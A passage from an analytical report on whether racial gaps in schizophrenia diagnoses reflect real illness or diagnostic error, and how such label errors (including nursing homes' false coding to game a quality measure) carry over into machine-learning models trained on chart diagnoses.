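Anglin and colleagues also adjusted for a social vulnerability score for each person's neighbourhood, which lowered the odds ratio for Black adults from 3.49 to 2.49. Mark Olfson, one of the researchers, said in Psychiatric Times' *Examining Ethnoracial Disparities in the Prevalence of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* (2026) that neighbourhood inequities may explain a meaningful part of the disparity.

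That is a fair reading if "may" is taken literally. The odds ratio fell by about 27 per cent on the logarithmic scale that logistic regression uses. The result also stopped being statistically significant, partly because the estimate became much less precise. With an interval as wide as the new one, even an unchanged odds ratio of 3.49 would not have been significant. The adjusted figures are compatible both with no remaining difference and with a larger difference than before.

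The adjustment also helps explain why the rates differ, but a model developer needs to know whether the diagnoses are correct. If deprived neighbourhoods make people ill, and Black Americans are more likely to live in them, then schizophrenia really is more common among Black Americans and the diagnoses are correct. So even an odds ratio that fell to 1 after adjustment would not show that any interviewer had made a mistake.

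### Symptoms people report themselves

Surveys in which people report their own hallucinations and unusual beliefs involve no clinician. Van der Ven and colleagues pooled 15 comparisons, most based on self-report and some on interviews. Black respondents scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than white respondents (interval 0.15 to 0.31). The paper's abstract gives 0.10, but its table lists that figure for Black and Asian respondents. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average Black respondent scored higher than about 59 per cent of white respondents.

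The difference was fairly consistent across settings, at 0.25 in community samples, 0.17 in colleges and 0.22 in clinical samples. Only one of the 15 comparisons, from an online screening site, went the other way. In a group of national surveys with 16,423 participants, 15.3 per cent of Black adults and 9.7 per cent of white adults reported psychotic experiences.

These results are part of why van der Ven and colleagues doubt that diagnostic bias explains the whole gap. They are convincing evidence of a difference in symptoms but not of a difference in schizophrenia, since mood disorders can also cause psychosis. Black Americans could therefore have more psychotic symptoms than white Americans but the same rate of schizophrenia. Latino Americans, for example, also reported more symptoms than white Americans, by 0.15 standard deviations, but their odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis were about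 the same (odds ratio 1.12, interval 0.74 to 1.69).

The questionnaires also may not measure the same thing in each group. For example, a man whom shop staff regularly follow around may truthfully agree that people are watching him. In one study that van der Ven and colleagues reviewed, Black participants who were not at high risk of psychosis rated themselves at least as severely as Black and white participants at high risk.

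### The dispute in England

Researchers in England have argued about the same problem for decades, and the differences there are larger. In *The social determinants of psychosis in migrant and ethnic minority populations*, Morgan and Hutchinson (2009) say there is no evidence that widespread misdiagnosis produces the high rates of diagnosed psychosis among Black people. They reject the critics' argument that psychiatrists, who are mostly white and influenced by stereotypes, mistake the distress of Black people in difficult circumstances for psychosis.

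Much of the argument depends on *Incidence of schizophrenia and other psychoses in ethnic minority groups* (Fearon, Kirkbride and colleagues, 2006). The researchers looked for everyone aged 16 to 64 who contacted mental health services with a first psychotic illness in south-east London, Nottingham and Bristol, and found 568 people. The table gives new cases per 100,000 people per year. The ratios are adjusted for age and sex, so they differ slightly from ratios calculated directly from the rates.

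| Diagnosis | White British | African-Caribbean | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 7.2 | 70.7 | 9.1 (6.6–12.6) |
| Manic psychosis | 2.2 | 15.5 | 8.0 (4.3–14.8) |
| Depressive psychosis | 3.6 | 12.3 | 3.1 (1.5–6.1) |
| All psychoses | 20.2 | 140.8 | 6.7 (5.4–8.3) |

Misdiagnosis does not easily explain the row for mania. If psychiatrists were mistaking Black patients' mania for schizophrenia, they should have recorded too little mania in Black patients, but they recorded eight times as much as in White British patients. If the whole excess of schizophrenia, 63.5 cases per 100,000, were really mania, the true rate of mania in African-Caribbean people would be 79 per 100,000, or 36 times the White British rate. Relabelling these cases would move the difference from one illness to another without changing the total for all psychoses. To explain away the difference,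 a critic has to argue that many of these people were not psychotic at all. Some English critics do argue this, but the Cincinnati study does not support them, because its experts agreed that the patients with mood disorders were psychotic.

These figures also illustrate the problem with hospital samples. Among people with either schizophrenia or mania, schizophrenia accounted for 82 per cent of the African-Caribbean cases and 77 per cent of the White British cases. A researcher who saw only these patients would find nearly the same mix in both groups, although schizophrenia was about nine times as common in the African-Caribbean population as in the White British population.

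Fearon and colleagues had a panel of clinicians agree on each diagnosis without knowing the patient's ethnicity. According to *Examining evidence for neighbourhood variation in the duration of untreated psychosis*, which used the London cases, the clinician who presented the case was responsible for concealing the patient's ethnicity. That clinician also sat on the panel, so someone who could know the patient's ethnicity wrote the summary, chose its contents and joined the discussion. This is better than no blinding, but weaker than the method the Cincinnati team used and tested.

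Later work has found smaller but still large differences. *Ethnic inequalities in the incidence of diagnosis of severe mental illness* (Halvorsrud, Nazroo and colleagues, 2019) combined 28 English studies. Schizophrenia diagnoses were 5.2 times as common in Black Caribbean people as in the majority population and 5.7 times as common in Black African people. Diagnoses of psychotic mood disorders were 2.9 and 4.1 times as common, respectively. White minorities, such as Irish and eastern European people, received schizophrenia diagnoses at 2.2 times the majority rate, which prejudice against Black patients can't explain. Poverty does not seem to explain the whole difference either. *Psychoses, ethnicity and socio-economic status* (2008), a study of East London, still found a ratio of 3.1 (interval 2.1 to 4.5) for Black Caribbean people after adjusting for socio-economic status.

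All these studies count people who reached a mental health service. Morgan and Hutchinson note that Black patients in Britain more often arrive through the police or the courts and that hospitals more often admit them against their will. If the authorities bring in Black people when comparable white people would have stayed at home, first-contact counts will exaggerate the difference in illness.

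Several facts that researchers cite as evidence for a real difference would also fit misdiagnosis. Rates of psychosis in the Caribbean are not especially high. *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* takes such comparisons with countries of origin as a sign that social conditions in the host country are responsible, but misdiagnosis by English psychiatrists would produce the same pattern. Studies have also found that the relative risk for Black Caribbean people is higher where they make up a smaller share of the local population. Isolation may make people ill, as Morgan and Hutchinson suggest, but psychiatrists who seldom meet Black patients may also misdiagnose them more often.

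The evidence on childhood separation is harder to attribute to misdiagnosis. Long separation from a parent before the age of 16 was about three times as common in people with a first psychotic episode as in the comparison group, and the association was similar in Black Caribbean and White British people. If a large share of the Black patients had been healthy people who were misdiagnosed, the association should have been weaker among them, because the misdiagnosed people would resemble the comparison group. This doesn't hold if separation also causes whatever the psychiatrists mistook for psychosis. In the comparison group, 31 per cent of Black Caribbean people had experienced such a separation, against 18 per cent of White British people. But even if separation tripled the risk of psychosis, this difference alone would make psychosis only about 1.2 times as common in the Black Caribbean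 population, so other hardships would have to account for most of the gap.

*The weaponization of medicine* puts more of the blame on clinicians. It cites experiments in which people responded less strongly to the pain of someone of another race, and suggests that clinicians with too little empathy see a sad Black patient as "mad" and a frightened one as "paranoid". The mechanism is plausible, but experiments on watching pain can't be used to estimate how many patients clinicians misdiagnose. The paper also accepts that discrimination and other stresses may make Black people more vulnerable to psychosis, so it does not really defend the premise that true rates are equal.

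The English ratios do not apply to the United States, where the health system is different and most Black people are neither recent migrants nor the children of recent migrants. But they make it hard to assume equal rates by default, because one population can apparently develop psychosis several times as often as another in the same city.

### Why the records cannot decide

A developer with a very large database might still hope to settle the matter from the diagnoses alone. The equation for a group's recorded rate rules this out:

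recorded rate = p_g(1 − b_g) + (1 − p_g)a_g.

The left-hand side comes from the database, which leaves one equation with three unknowns: the true rate p_g, the false-negative label rate b_g and the false-positive label rate a_g. Including a second group adds one equation and three more unknowns.

The recorded rate is consistent with any true rate. Let r be the recorded rate and p any true rate between 0 and 1. If p is at least as large as r and not zero, clinicians would record r by making no false diagnoses (a_g = 0) and missing a fraction b_g = 1 − r/p of true cases. If p is smaller than r, they would record r by missing no true cases (b_g = 0) and falsely diagnosing a fraction a_g = (r − p)/(1 − p) of people without the disorder. If p and r are both zero, no errors are needed. In every case both error rates lie between 0 and 1. Adding more patients makes r more precise but does not narrow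 the possible values of p.

Looking at patients with particular symptoms or histories doesn't help either, because the same equation applies within each kind of patient, and each kind has its own true rate and two error rates.

The household survey is a good example because an interviewer's diagnosis is also a label that may be wrong. In each row of the table, interviewers would record the disorder in 4.1 per cent of Black adults and 1.2 per cent of white adults.

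| Explanation | True rate, Black adults | True rate, white adults | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| False diagnoses in Black adults | 1.2% | 1.2% | a_g = 2.9% for Black adults |
| A real difference | 4.1% | 1.2% | None |
| Missed cases in white adults | 4.1% | 4.1% | b_g = 71% for white adults |
| Some of each | 2.4% | 1.2% | a_g = 1.7% for Black adults |

In the first row, interviewers diagnose everyone who has the disorder and make no mistakes with white adults. The 1.2 per cent of Black adults who have the disorder receive a diagnosis, and so do 2.9 per cent of the other 98.8 per cent, for a total of 4.1 per cent. Interviewers who were right about 97 out of every 100 Black adults without the disorder would therefore more than triple its apparent frequency among Black adults. When a disorder is this rare, even a small error rate among people without it can produce more false diagnoses than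 there are real cases.

An error of 2.9 per cent would require a high rate of misdiagnosis, but the Cincinnati figures do not rule it out. In the survey, 9.3 per cent of Black adults had psychotic symptoms. If only 1.2 per cent had the disorder, about 8.1 per cent had symptoms without it, and interviewers must have misdiagnosed more than a third of that group while making no such mistakes with white adults. In Cincinnati, structured interviewers gave a schizophrenia-spectrum or schizoaffective diagnosis to 11 of the 39 Black patients and 5 of the 40 white patients whom the experts judged to have a mood disorder.

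Suppose interviewers in the household survey misdiagnosed the same shares of people who had symptoms without the disorder, and missed no real cases. The true rates would then be about 2.1 per cent for Black adults and 0.7 per cent for white adults, so a threefold difference, nearly the whole gap, would remain. But with the Cincinnati figure for Black men alone, 8 of 17, false diagnoses would come to more than 4.1 per cent of Black adults even if none of them had the disorder, which leaves no room for real cases. Neither calculation is persuasive, partly because psychotic inpatients are a poor guide to people interviewed at home. But the two results show how much the estimate depends on an error rate that nobody has measured in the general population.

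Chart diagnoses also miss people who never see a clinician. UChicago Medicine's *Social vulnerability linked with mental health and substance use disorders* describes another analysis of the same national survey. In the most vulnerable areas, 48 per cent of people with a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder had gone without treatment, compared with none in the least vulnerable areas. If Black Americans are more likely to live in the vulnerable areas, hospital records may hide part of a real difference while false diagnoses exaggerate it.

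### Biased diagnosis and unjust causes

Racism could contribute to the gap whether the gap reflects diagnostic error or real illness. Bias may lead a psychiatrist to overlook a Black patient's mania and misdiagnose schizophrenia. Segregation that keeps Black families in deprived neighbourhoods may also cause more of them to develop schizophrenia, in which case those diagnoses are correct. Anglin, Ereshefsky and colleagues (2021), in *From Womb to Neighborhood*, review the American evidence connecting social conditions with psychosis. *A meta-analysis of the role of neighborhood deprivation in psychotic disorders* found that rates of these disorders were 79 per cent higher in more deprived areas, although some of the difference could arise because people who become ill lose income and move somewhere cheaper.

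The causes are not well understood. Olfson suggests that complications of pregnancy and birth may be one link between poor neighbourhoods and psychosis. Morgan and Hutchinson cite research that found no excess of such complications in Britain's Caribbean population. They locate the problem "in" society and complain that the dispute over misdiagnosis has led governments to concentrate on reforming psychiatry while doing nothing to prevent the illness.

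The gap could reflect both a real difference in illness and diagnostic error. Olfson helped produce the best American evidence for a real difference, and in the same interview he warned clinicians about their tendency to diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients who have mood or trauma symptoms. Both positions would be justified if, as in the fourth row of the table above, the illness is twice as common in Black adults and false diagnoses account for the rest of the gap.

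A developer needs to know how much of the gap is error and how much is real. Some methods of correcting labels assume that the true rates are equal, and so treat the whole gap as error. If the gap is real, a model corrected this way will underestimate the risk for Black patients and may leave some of them without treatment. If the gap is error and the developer leaves the labels alone, the model will help put people with bipolar disorder on the wrong drugs. A developer who knows only that the gap is unjust can't tell which of these mistakes to worry about.

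### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would combine the two best designs so far, a population sample and race-blinded experts. The household survey recorded its interviews unless the respondent objected. Editors could transcribe a sample of the recordings and remove signs of race, as the Cincinnati team did, and experts could then diagnose the respondents again from the transcripts. The sample would have to include people with no recorded disorder so that the experts could find missed cases. If they still found a threefold difference, the interviewers' knowledge of race could not be the main reason for it, but if the difference disappeared, most of it was probably error.

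Even this could miss some errors, because a transcript contains only the answers to questions that somebody asked. If interviewers asked Black respondents less about their moods, the experts would have the same incomplete history and might make the same mistake. A second interviewer could show how often this happened by questioning a subset of people in more depth and consulting relatives' accounts and old medical records.

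Following newly diagnosed patients for several years would also help to separate the explanations, because schizophrenia and mood disorders differ in when psychosis occurs. Blinded experts could then review the course of each illness. If the first diagnosis proved wrong more often for Black patients, that would be good evidence of biased labels. Treatment complicates the comparison, because antipsychotic drugs can suppress psychosis between mood episodes and make schizophrenia look like a mood disorder.

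A cheaper experiment would give clinicians identical case histories and vary only the patient's stated race. This could show that race changes a clinician's diagnosis, but it would not measure how common schizophrenia is in either group, so it could not show how much of the gap comes from diagnostic error and how much from a real difference in illness.

Any population study will also need to be large. At a true rate of 1.2 per cent, a random sample of 1,000 white adults would contain about 12 people with the disorder. To address this, the household survey invited everyone who reported psychotic symptoms at screening to a full interview, but only a fraction of those who reported none. Its odds ratio was still very imprecise.

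## Label bias, random label error and the wrong target

A developer who knew how much of the racial gap was error would still need to know what kind of error it was. Suppose a database contains 100 false diagnoses of schizophrenia. Clinicians may have misjudged difficult cases, or an administrator may have entered a diagnosis that nobody believed. A second opinion from a better psychiatrist would help to measure the clinicians' errors, but it isn't needed to find the administrator's.

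### Four kinds of mistaken label

Machine-learning researchers call wrong labels "label noise", whatever the cause. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues, 2023) sorts label noise by what the chance of a mistake depends on. The table follows the same order but puts errors that depend on a patient's group in a separate row. Here x is a patient's features and g is the patient's group.

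| Kind of error | False-positive label rate | False-negative label rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | e | e | A clerk enters the wrong code for one patient in fifty |
| Class-dependent | a | b | Clinicians miss real cases more often than they make false diagnoses, equally in every group |
| Group-dependent | a_g | b_g | Clinicians make more false diagnoses in Black patients |
| Case-dependent | a(x, g) | b(x, g) | Clinicians make more false diagnoses in patients who hear voices |

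Each row is a special case of the row below it. For example, a class-dependent error is a group-dependent error whose rates are the same in every group.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write random error as P(ỹ) = P(y), where y is the true class and ỹ the recorded one. Taken literally, this formula is too loose, because it requires only that the recorded rate equal the true rate. If clinicians mislabel every patient with the same probability, the two rates are equal only when half the patients have the disorder. In the table, random error therefore means that every patient has the same chance of being mislabeled.

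"Label bias" is a narrower term, for errors that tend to go in one direction. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, measure it as the share of truly positive people in a disadvantaged group whose labels were switched to negative. In the symbols used here, this is b_g for that group, with every other error rate at zero. They chose this direction because a positive label in their datasets usually brings a benefit, such as a loan or medical attention. A false diagnosis of schizophrenia is a harm, so the corresponding rate in this case is a_g for Black patients. When Ceccon and colleagues introduced label bias and underrepresentation of the disadvantaged group into training data, label bias made models discriminate more than underrepresentation did.

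Error rates can also differ between groups if no clinician leans towards or against diagnosing schizophrenia. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) gives an example in which group A's labels are all correct and a quarter of group B's are wrong in each class. If 30 per cent of each group has schizophrenia, clinicians making these mistakes would diagnose it in 30 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. Group B's rate is higher because most of its members don't have the disorder, so false diagnoses outnumber missed ones. Clinicians who are simply more careless with Black patients can therefore produce the same excess of diagnoses as prejudiced clinicians.

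### Why more records remove only some errors

Random errors in yes-or-no labels only roughly cancel out in a large dataset. Suppose clinicians mislabel 10 per cent of patients at random, and 30 per cent of a group of patients with similar features have schizophrenia. The expected share recorded as having schizophrenia is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 34 per cent. Chance would typically move the recorded share about 5 percentage points away from 34 in a sample of 100 such patients, but only about half a point in a sample of 10,000. More records therefore reduce the scatter but do not correct the shift from 30 to 34.

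For many purposes the shift does no harm. If p is the true share in any set of similar patients, the recorded share is

e + p(1 − 2e),

which rises steadily with p as long as e is below one half. Patients who are more likely to have the disorder still come out higher, and a true share of 50 per cent stays at 50 per cent. With enough records, a model trained on these labels can sort patients into likely and unlikely cases as well as one trained on perfect labels. This is the sense in which random error averages out.

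With class-dependent error, a fraction a of patients without schizophrenia are recorded as having it, and a fraction b of patients with schizophrenia are recorded as not having it. If the true share with schizophrenia is p, the recorded share is a + p(1 − a − b). The ranking of patients stays the same if a and b add up to less than 1, but the cut-off moves. When a is 0.05 and b is 0.10, a recorded share of 50 per cent corresponds to a true share of about 53 per cent. These errors also shrink real differences between groups. At the same rates, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear in the records as 8.5.

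Group-dependent error can make the ranking of patients wrong. In the two invented groups from the start, b_g was 0.10 in both, while a_g was 0.05 in the first group and 0.20 in the second. Clinicians would therefore diagnose schizophrenia in 39 per cent of first-group patients whose true probability of having it is 0.40, and in 41 per cent of second-group patients whose true probability is 0.30. Ranking patients by these diagnosis rates would put the second-group patients higher, although they are less likely to have schizophrenia. More records would make the estimates of the two rates more precise but wouldn't correct the order, because the extra errors in the second group are all false diagnoses and nothing in the data offsets them.

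### The algorithm that predicted costs

In all four kinds of error, somebody tries to record Y and sometimes gets it wrong. A developer can also train a model on accurate records of the wrong thing. If C is the recorded quantity and Y is what the developer cares about, then L = C for every patient, but C differs from Y.

The best-known example is an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that it predicted the cost of a patient's care instead of how ill the patient was. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on white patients who were equally ill. At the same risk score, Black patients were therefore considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.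 Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those given extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The bias could have arisen even if every bill in the data was correct. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets*, the cost predictions were equally accurate for Black and white patients, so a developer who tested the model against recorded costs would have found no racial bias. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer found the same bias in a larger, national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then reduced it by 86 per cent, on one measure, by changing the target to a combination of predicted cost and predicted health.

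A practical way to tell label error from a wrong target is to ask whether the person who made the entry would change it after learning all the facts about the patient. Without such a test, all label error could count as a wrong target, since even a mistaken chart diagnosis accurately records what the psychiatrist decided. A psychiatrist who learned that a patient had only ever heard voices while manic would withdraw a diagnosis of schizophrenia. A billing clerk who learned that a patient was much sicker than the bills suggested would leave the bills as they were. Rechecking the entries can therefore correct the psychiatrist's label, but the developer of the cost model needs a different column of data.

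### Labels only for people whom clinicians examined

Labels can also be missing, because some people never see a clinician. Let S = 1 if a clinician examined the person. The developer can use the database to estimate P(Y = 1 | x, S = 1), the chance of the disorder among examined people with features x, but may want P(Y = 1 | x), the chance among everyone with those features. The two are equal if ill and healthy people with the same features are equally likely to be examined.

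In the invented example below, clinicians never make a mistake and the disorder is equally common in both groups. They examine half of group A, chosen without regard to how ill people are. In group B they mostly see people whom police or relatives brought in.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the same recorded features | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who have the disorder | 200 | 200 |
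| People whom clinicians examine | 500 | 200 |
| Correct diagnoses among them | 100 | 80 |
| Rate if the developer uses only examined people | 20% | 40% |
| Rate if the developer counts everyone else as healthy | 10% | 8% |

The disorder looks twice as common in group B if the developer leaves out the unexamined people, and slightly rarer in group B if the developer counts them as healthy. The second choice, which is easy to make by coding "no diagnosis on file" as L = 0, turns missing labels into false negatives. Having race-blinded experts re-diagnose every examined patient would not change any of these numbers, so correcting them has to include finding and examining some of the people who never came.

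The same problem arises with laboratory tests. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care* cites intensive-care research in which clinicians ordered tests such as blood lactate unequally for patients of different races. A model trained on the results can become biased even if the laboratory measures every sample correctly.

### False codes in nursing homes

American nursing homes have recorded schizophrenia in residents to lower their reported rate of antipsychotic use, regardless of what anyone believed about the patient. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance, publishes the share of each home's long-stay residents who receive antipsychotics, and since 2015 has counted it towards the home's star rating. Homes sometimes use these drugs to sedate residents with dementia, in whom they increase the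 risk of death. CMS excludes residents with schizophrenia from the calculation because antipsychotics are an accepted treatment for them. A home can therefore improve its rating by recording schizophrenia in residents who take the drugs.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) reviewed inspections of 40 nursing homes, and staff at several admitted doing this. "We knew the residents didn't have schizophrenia," one administrator said. According to HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026), one home's reported rate of antipsychotic use fell from more than 80 per cent to 5 per cent within a few years as staff added schizophrenia diagnoses. Some homes had software that alerted nurses to any resident on an antipsychotic without the diagnosis. Company officials told staff at two homes to record schizophrenia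 for residents who took antipsychotics and had any of more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy and coma.

The inspector general did not choose the 40 homes to represent the country, and estimates of how widespread the practice is vary. HHS OIG's *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* compared the homes' own reports with Medicare claims, the bills and visit records clinicians submit. Schizophrenia cases found only in the homes' reports rose by 194 per cent from 2015 to 2019. In 99 homes, at least a fifth of all residents were such cases. But Brown University School of Public Health's *Brown Study Challenges Common Perceptions of Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes* (2024) describes a smaller rise among residents with dementia in 13,000 homes. Diagnoses that exempt a resident from the measure rose from 2.2 per cent to a peak of 2.9 per cent. Theresa Shireman, who led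 the study, thinks most homes are behaving properly.

Both findings can be right if a small number of homes do most of the false coding. The rise that Shireman's team found is small as a share of residents but larger as a share of diagnoses. If the true rate stayed at 2.2 per cent, about a quarter of the diagnoses at the peak were false. A model trained on those diagnoses to recognise schizophrenia in residents would have the wrong label on about a quarter of its positive examples.

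Chen and Grabowski (2023), in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, compared nursing homes' reports with claims for 238,778 residents, counting each resident once per quarter. Homes reported schizophrenia in 94,275 of these resident-quarters, and only 54.8 per cent had a matching diagnosis in the claims from the previous year. If the claims were always right, the false-positive label rate would be 3.9 per cent and the false-negative rate 14.6 per cent. But claims can miss an old diagnosis that no one recorded at a visit that year, and they can include a false one if the medical director who invented it also put it on a bill.

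In the table of errors, this is case-dependent error, because the chance of a false label depends on whether the resident takes an antipsychotic and which home they live in. It also resembles the cost algorithm, because explaining the facts to staff who already knew them would not change the entry. In these homes the label comes close to recording that a resident takes antipsychotics and that the home wants to hide it. Training staff to recognise their biases would therefore do little good. CMS has to remove the incentive, or a developer has to find labels from people who don't have that incentive.

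CMS has taken the second route. Its memorandum *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) announced that from January 2026 it would check nursing homes' reports of schizophrenia against claims. The national rate of antipsychotic use would rise from 14.64 to 16.98 per cent under the new method, partly because the claims also include prescriptions that homes had not reported. The stricter rule for accepting a diagnosis removed false positives but introduced some false negatives. WHCA's *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation* reports that the check failed to exempt some residents with a history of schizophrenia, and that CMS planned to correct this in April 2026.

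In research by Shubing Cai and colleagues on residents with dementia between 2011 and 2017, the likelihood of a schizophrenia diagnosis rose more for Black residents than for white residents, even within the same home (reported in Psychiatric News, 2021). A false diagnosis improves a home's rating as much for a white resident as for a Black one, but staff may have found the diagnosis more believable in Black residents or given them antipsychotics more often.

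Checking diagnoses against claims will not necessarily remove a racial gap. In Chen and Grabowski's data, Black residents accounted for 13.9 per cent of resident-quarters but 21.0 per cent of those in which both sources recorded schizophrenia. That works out at a supported diagnosis in about 6.8 per cent of Black residents' quarters and 4.2 per cent of white residents'. The claims come from clinicians, so the remaining gap could reflect a real difference in illness or the ordinary diagnostic bias that researchers have studied in hospitals.

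### A symptom that counts for more in one group

The Cincinnati interviewers appear to have noticed Black men's mood symptoms but given them less weight. A clinician can make this mistake only with patients who have mood symptoms, so the error depends on symptoms as well as race, and a single a_g for each group is not enough to describe it.

Suppose that in each of two groups, 40 of every 100 patients without schizophrenia hear voices. Clinicians misdiagnose 3 of these 40 with schizophrenia in the first group and 18 in the second. Among the 60 who do not hear voices, they misdiagnose 2 in each group. The overall false-positive label rates are then 5 and 20 per cent, as in the earlier example. A developer who applied the 20 per cent rate to everyone in the second group would correct too much for patients who do not hear voices, whose rate is about 3 per cent in both groups, and too little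 for those who do, whose rate is 45 per cent. A better correction requires a reference sample large enough to estimate the error separately for each symptom and group. The Cincinnati study, which included 17 Black men, was much too small to provide these estimates.

The same overall rates can also arise when a patient's race doesn't affect how clinicians diagnose them. If clinicians misdiagnose 45 per cent of patients who hear voices and 3.3 per cent of the rest, a group in which more patients hear voices will have a higher a_g. This was a possible explanation for the results of the six-site study, where the Black patients had more severe psychosis. In that case the developer should correct the labels by symptom, without using race.

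Sometimes the database doesn't include the clinician's reason for a diagnosis. *Pathologizing Bias*, a student paper by Kennedy (2022), summarises a 2012 study by Eack and colleagues in which interviewers also rated how honest each patient seemed. They rated Black patients as dishonest more often, and people who seemed dishonest were about 1.5 times as likely to receive a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Hospital charts seldom include a rating of how much the psychiatrist trusted the patient. A developer who doesn't know which patients were distrusted can't estimate the error for them, only the average error for everyone with the same recorded features.

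### Correct diagnoses that come late

Suppose a woman develops schizophrenia at 20 but has a diagnosis of depression until she is correctly diagnosed at 26. Whether her label is wrong depends on the date and on how Y is defined. If Y means "has schizophrenia now", her label is a false negative from the time she first met the criteria until she was 26, and correct afterwards. If Y means "ever develops schizophrenia", her label is wrong in a database that ends when she is 24 and right in one that ends when she is 30.

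Delays in diagnosis can produce group-dependent error even if every patient eventually gets the right diagnosis. Suppose that half of the remaining undiagnosed patients are diagnosed every year in one group and every three years in the other. Two years after the illness begins, clinicians will have missed 25 per cent of cases in the first group and 63 per cent in the second. After twelve years, they will have missed almost none in the first and about 6 per cent in the second. Adding more patients with two years of records would not reduce the error, but following the same patients for longer would nearly remove it.

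The fix is to relabel the earlier years with the later diagnosis and exclude patients whose records are too short. Relabeling needs some caution, because a patient in the second month of illness does not yet meet the six-month criterion for schizophrenia. The later diagnosis may also be the biased one. When a Black patient's chart changes from bipolar disorder to schizophrenia, the change may correct an earlier error or replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

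### A criterion that fits one culture badly

In some churches, people commonly hear God or a dead relative speak to them and consider it normal. Suppose the diagnostic criteria counted every such voice as a hallucination, and a clinician applied them exactly as written. Y has so far meant meeting the criteria, so the clinician has made no error, L equals Y for every patient, and a_g is zero.

If the diagnosis is nevertheless wrong about these churchgoers, the error is in the target. The criteria are a proxy for an illness, much as cost was a proxy for need, and they overstate the illness in one group. The usual checks would not reveal this. A structured interview would use the same criteria, and race-blinded experts would apply them just as the first clinician did. This is the only case here in which a reference sample that followed the manual perfectly would confirm the biased diagnoses.

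To correct the labels, a developer would need evidence of illness that does not depend on the disputed criterion, such as whether people who meet it later lose their jobs or their ability to look after themselves. If churchgoers who hear voices are living as well twenty years later as churchgoers who don't, while other people who hear voices decline, then hearing voices probably indicates something different among churchgoers.

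The answer changes if the manual tells clinicians to disregard experiences that are normal in the patient's culture. A clinician who counted the voices anyway would be misapplying the criteria. The result would be an ordinary false positive, which an expert who knew the church could correct.

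## How a trained model reproduces or enlarges diagnostic error

A classifier trained on chart diagnoses predicts how often clinicians diagnose schizophrenia in patients with the same features. If clinicians make more errors in one group than in another, the model's predictions will also differ between the groups, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### The probability a model learns

The earlier equation for a group's recorded rate also holds for the patients in group g who have the same features x, but the true rate and both error rates can then vary with x. Two assumptions make it simpler. The first is that the chance of an error depends only on whether the patient has the disorder and which group the patient belongs to, so the error rates are a_g and b_g whatever the other features. The second is that patients with the same features are equally likely to have schizophrenia in either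 group. (Schizophrenia can still be more common in one group, if that group has more patients with the relevant features.) The equation then becomes

P(L=1 | x, g) = a_g + (1 − a_g − b_g) P(Y=1 | x).

A model that fits its training data well will predict this quantity and not P(Y=1 | x).

For example, let a_g be 0.24 in group A and 0.05 in group B. Strakowski and colleagues found that, among patients with mood disorders, ward psychiatrists in Cincinnati gave a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis to about 24% of Black men and 5% of other patients. Let b_g be zero in both groups, since the study provides no estimate of it. The numbers are only illustrative because the study had so few patients.

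| True probability of schizophrenia | Prediction in group A | Prediction in group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.190 |
| 0.10 | 0.316 | 0.145 | 0.171 |
| 0.40 | 0.544 | 0.430 | 0.114 |
| 0.90 | 0.924 | 0.905 | 0.019 |

The difference is 0.19 times the probability that the patient does not have schizophrenia. It shrinks towards the bottom of the table because clinicians can falsely diagnose schizophrenia only in someone without it.

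A logistic regression that gives race a single weight can't reproduce this pattern exactly, so it will overstate the difference between the groups for some patients and understate it for others. The first assumption is also doubtful, because psychiatrists probably make fewer mistakes with a patient whose mania is obvious than with one who is hard to classify. With the same average error rates, the difference would then be smaller for clear cases and larger for ambiguous ones.

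### What a cut-off does to the difference

Hospitals often turn a predicted probability into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a hospital flags every patient whose predicted probability is at least one half. With b_g at zero, a cut-off of t on the prediction corresponds to a true probability of

(t − a_g) / (1 − a_g).

With t at one half, the model flags patients whose true probability is above about 0.34 in group A and 0.47 in group B. A patient whose true probability is 0.40 gets a prediction of 0.54 in group A and 0.43 in group B, so the model flags this patient only in group A.

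Clinicians treated these borderline patients less unequally than the model does. They diagnosed schizophrenia in 54 per cent of them in group A and 43 per cent in group B, whereas the model flags all of them in group A and none in group B. In clearer cases, the cut-off reduces the difference between the groups. Where the true probability is 0.10, clinicians diagnosed about 32 per cent of patients in group A and 15 per cent in group B, while the model flags nobody. Where it is 0.90, the model flags everyone.

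The overall effect therefore depends on how many patients fall between the two cut-offs. The table compares two invented clinics. Each has 1,000 patients from each group, and 300 patients in each group have schizophrenia.

| | Clinic with many borderline patients | Clinic with none |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per group with a true probability of 0.10 | 500 | 750 |
| Patients per group with a true probability of 0.40 | 400 | 0 |
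| Patients per group with a true probability of 0.90 | 100 | 250 |
| Clinicians' diagnoses, group A | 468 | 468 |
| Clinicians' diagnoses, group B | 335 | 335 |
| Model's flags, group A | 500 | 250 |
| Model's flags, group B | 100 | 250 |

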